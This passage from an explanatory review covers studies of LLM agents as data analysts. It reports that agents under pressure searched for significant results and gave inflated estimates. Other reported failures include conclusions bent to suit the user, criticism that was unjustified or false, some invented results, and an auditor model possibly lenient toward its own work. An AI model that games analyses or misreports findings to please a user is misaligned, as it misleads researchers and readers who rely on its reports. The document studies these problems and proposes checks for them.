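Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, repeated the finance experiment with 150 Claude agents and ten years of trades in a large US stock fund. It cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The agents disagreed most about how fast trading volume had grown, with the middle half of their estimates spanning 10.7 percentage points a year. Some agents had measured volume in shares and others in dollars, and this choice explained 95% of the variation. The fund's price rose over the period, so dollars traded grew faster than shares traded. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most 0.25 points. For three of the six hypotheses, though, the most important single choice explained 21% of the variation or less.

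Gao and Xiao then had other AI agents review each report and the original agents revise their work, but the spread hardly changed. It shrank sharply only after the original agents read the five top-rated reports. Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation, and agreement produced by imitation is not evidence that the shared answer is right.

Agents can also agree because they tend to make the same analytical choices. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, had GPT-5.2 write code to analyse the dataset that the 164 human teams had used. Its estimates varied less than the teams' and, on the more complex hypotheses, centred on different values. GPT-5.2 mostly fitted a straight-line trend, whereas people also averaged the relative changes from one period to the next. It also rarely removed outliers, perhaps partly because it received only a description of the confidential data and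 so could not look for them. Huang and colleagues take no position on whether the LLM or the people were right.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found more variety. They gave the immigration question to Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) 20 times each. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 17 per team for a random sample of 20 human teams. In all three groups, most models showed no significant effect. But according to an earlier draft, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, nearly every agent run planned to use a similar set of 17 to 22 wealthy countries, while the human teams used several different samples.

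There is less evidence on version changes. Huang and colleagues found that four successive OpenAI reasoning models, from o3 to GPT-5.2, chose broadly similar methods. Gao and Xiao found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each tended to use particular measures, so switching to another model from the same company can change an estimate. Most prompts whose labels led to false findings with one LLM did not do so with the next. An analyst can avoid such changes by downloading an open model, or by requesting a dated version of an LLM, as Huang and colleagues did, though that works only until the provider withdraws it.

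### Instructions that favour a result

An agent that answers test questions correctly may still change its conclusion to suit the user. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, treat the capacity to reach correct conclusions and the stability of those conclusions as separate properties.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, measured stability in 4,946 analyses by four LLMs from 2025. The analyses used the referee records, an experiment on programmers who used AI tools, and a long-running US election survey. The researchers fixed in advance the quantity that each analysis had to estimate. Some prompts were neutral, some described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and some encouraged the LLM to look for analyses that supported it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the full record of each run and rejected those with serious faults, such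 as invented results, which left about 67% of the runs.

The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher with the strongest encouragement than with the sceptical description, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the programming experiment. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. The audit rejected 21% to 23% of the runs without encouragement and 53% to 57% of the runs with it. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gaps but did not close them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts, and its own runs had the lowest rejection rate, at 18%. Its analyses may have been better, or it may have been lenient towards its own style.

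In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) report that Asher and colleagues (2026) put increasing pressure on two coding agents as they reanalysed four political science datasets in which the original researchers had found little or no effect. The agents' estimates were stable under ordinary prompts, and they refused direct requests for a significant result, calling them scientific misconduct. When a prompt presented the search for a significant result as legitimate methodological work, the agents tried many specifications and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the study's design left more room for choice. The refusals therefore depended on how the user described the task, and a user could trigger the search without meaning to.

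In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, pressure to favour supporting results changed the written conclusions much more than the regressions. With a neutral prompt, 2 of 20 Claude Code runs concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy. Under pressure, 18 of 20 did, although the share of significantly negative estimates in a run rose only from 19% to 26%. The number of Codex runs reaching that conclusion rose from 3 to 5, which could be chance. With the neutral prompt, Claude Code's plans often stated in advance what evidence would count as support, but under pressure they tended to omit such rules. Analysts can write the rule themselves and have ordinary code apply it to the regression output.

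Pressure towards criticism can distort a report as well. Balani and Panda gave an LLM summaries of invented study results, collected 30 replies for each combination of four prompts and four kinds of result, and had another LLM judge the 480 replies. When the prompt demanded harsh criticism, 29 of 30 replies cast unjustified doubt on a real and consistent effect. When the prompt pushed for signs of significance in a study too small to settle the question, all 30 replies misdescribed it. Most of them called the study good evidence that there was no effect, rather than claiming one. With a neutral prompt, only 1 of 60 replies about these two studies was wrong. A user who demands ruthless criticism to get an honest review may therefore get false alarms.

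### Opposed beliefs and the gap between human teams

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave each agent a belief that real researchers hold and asked for a rigorous analysis, without telling it to look for any particular result. They studied four questions, including whether coffee affects health and whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, and assigned each belief to twenty agents. Each agent ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 for its report.

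On the immigration question, 42 human teams had stated their views, and the average estimates of those for and against immigration differed by 0.028. The estimates of agents with opposed beliefs differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. The agents' estimates still differed by 0.008 after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real link to people's attitudes, so the data cannot have caused that part of the gap.

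In the full logs, agents with opposed beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. They then moved towards different methods, which opened a gap between their results, and their choice of a final model widened it. In one case, two agents found almost the same negative association, and each responded in a way that a careful analyst could defend. The agent that opposed immigration treated the association as evidence, while the agent that favoured immigration attributed it to differences between countries and kept adjusting its analysis.

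GPT-5.4 reviewed the 160 reports and found no major error in 137 of them (86%). People with advanced statistical training reviewed 40, and a majority of the three reviewers passed 31 (78%). Both GPT-5.4 and the human reviewers received a summary of the chosen method, much as a journal's readers would, but not the 99 models that the agent had discarded. The human reviewers agreed with each other only weakly (0.30 on a chance-corrected scale), so a pass is not strong evidence that an analysis is sound. The results do show that reviewing a final report seldom reveals that the reported model was selected from many.

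A stated belief had a weaker effect in the draft by Alizadeh and colleagues. Telling the agents that immigration reduces support for social policy raised the number of supporting verdicts from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. One likely reason is that Miao and colleagues compared two opposed beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. Miao and colleagues also made every agent search 100 models and report one, which gave a belief more chances to influence the result. Twenty runs per condition are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either agent.

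### The m-value

A p-value takes the chosen analysis as given and asks how often other samples of data would produce a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value" (multiverse value), which takes the data as given and asks how often other acceptable analyses would produce such a result:

*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it)

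Suppose the retailer's analyst reports that late delivery raises the share of customers who leave by 9 points. Agents run 200 other acceptable analyses of the same file, and 4 of them give 9 points or more. The smaller share is 4 / 200 = 0.02, and doubling it gives an m-value of 0.04. The p-value could still be 0.001, in which case a reader would know that the result is unlikely to be a sampling accident and that few other analyses would have produced an effect that large.

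Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a procedure they call the Agentic Bootstrap. An LLM writes personas with opposed and neutral views. Agents with each persona analyse the data several times and log every model they fit, including those they would never report. Reviewer agents discard the models with major errors, and the remaining results form the reference distribution. For the immigration question, 4,392 of more than 6,000 models passed review, and the procedure cost about $100. The middle 95% of the estimated effects was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

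About 13.5% of the human teams' analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if those analyses were typical of the reference distribution. Among statistically significant human results, the share was 40%. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. But some human results may look extreme only because the agents' distribution is too narrow. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that none of the agents had tried, and Gao and Xiao also found that agents explore a narrower range than people.

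The m-values also depend on the agents that produce them. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the distribution with Codex, the new m-values ranked the human analyses in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93). The two versions agreed on whether an analysis fell below 0.05 in 93% of cases, but assuming that none did would have matched the first version in about 86%. Two LLMs can also have the same blind spots.

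In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica Hullman (2026) objects to counting results across models at all. Only one process generated the data, and the models are not random draws from anything, so the share with a significant result has no clear meaning. Claude Code produced such a count when Hullman used it to vary the analysis in one of Hullman's own papers. Miao and colleagues partly answer the objection by defining the m-value relative to a stated distribution of analyses, but somebody still has to choose the personas and reviewers. A small m-value also does not show that an analysis is wrong. If most agents adjusted for birthweight when estimating the effect of smoking on infant deaths, the one analyst who correctly left it out could get a very small m-value.

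### Cheap repetition as a check and as a loophole

Research teams have seldom had the resources to measure how much a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. In *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis*, Hullman suggested that LLM assistants could help people keep track of assumptions and alternatives. Agents can now also run the alternatives. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the possible choices for a published study, another rejects the invalid ones before seeing any results, and a third runs every remaining combination. They applied it to ten papers from a management journal for tens of dollars each. The share of valid analyses that kept both the direction and the significance of a published result ranged from 0% to 78%. The papers mostly did not mention the choices that could overturn their conclusions.

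Such a system also varies from run to run. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) analysed each paper only once, with a single agent rating the choices, and its authors acknowledge that other agents might have produced a different list and results. They also could not tell whether the agents had analysed the papers independently or remembered published critiques of them.

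The same low cost helps a researcher who wants a particular answer. An analysis in the study by Miao and colleagues cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes. If neutral runs reach the desired conclusion one time in ten, as Claude Code's did on immigration, getting it would take ten runs on average, or about $17. No run would contain an improper instruction, and the chosen report could pass review.

Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their exact prompts and the spread of results along with their code and data. Publishing the prompt does not reveal how many runs the researcher threw away, but if the data are public, a sceptical reader can run the agents again and see where the reported result falls among the new results. Outsiders cannot do this with the retailer's private file, so the retailer would have to keep a complete log of its runs or have someone who does not care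 about the answer do the repeated runs.

Repeated runs are most useful for finding which choice causes the disagreement, because the analyst can then settle it by going back to the question. If some agents measure complaints and others measure complaints per order, the retailer has to decide whether it wants to know how much work its complaints staff will have or how often an order goes wrong. Averaging the 20% rise and the 20% fall would give zero, which answers neither question.
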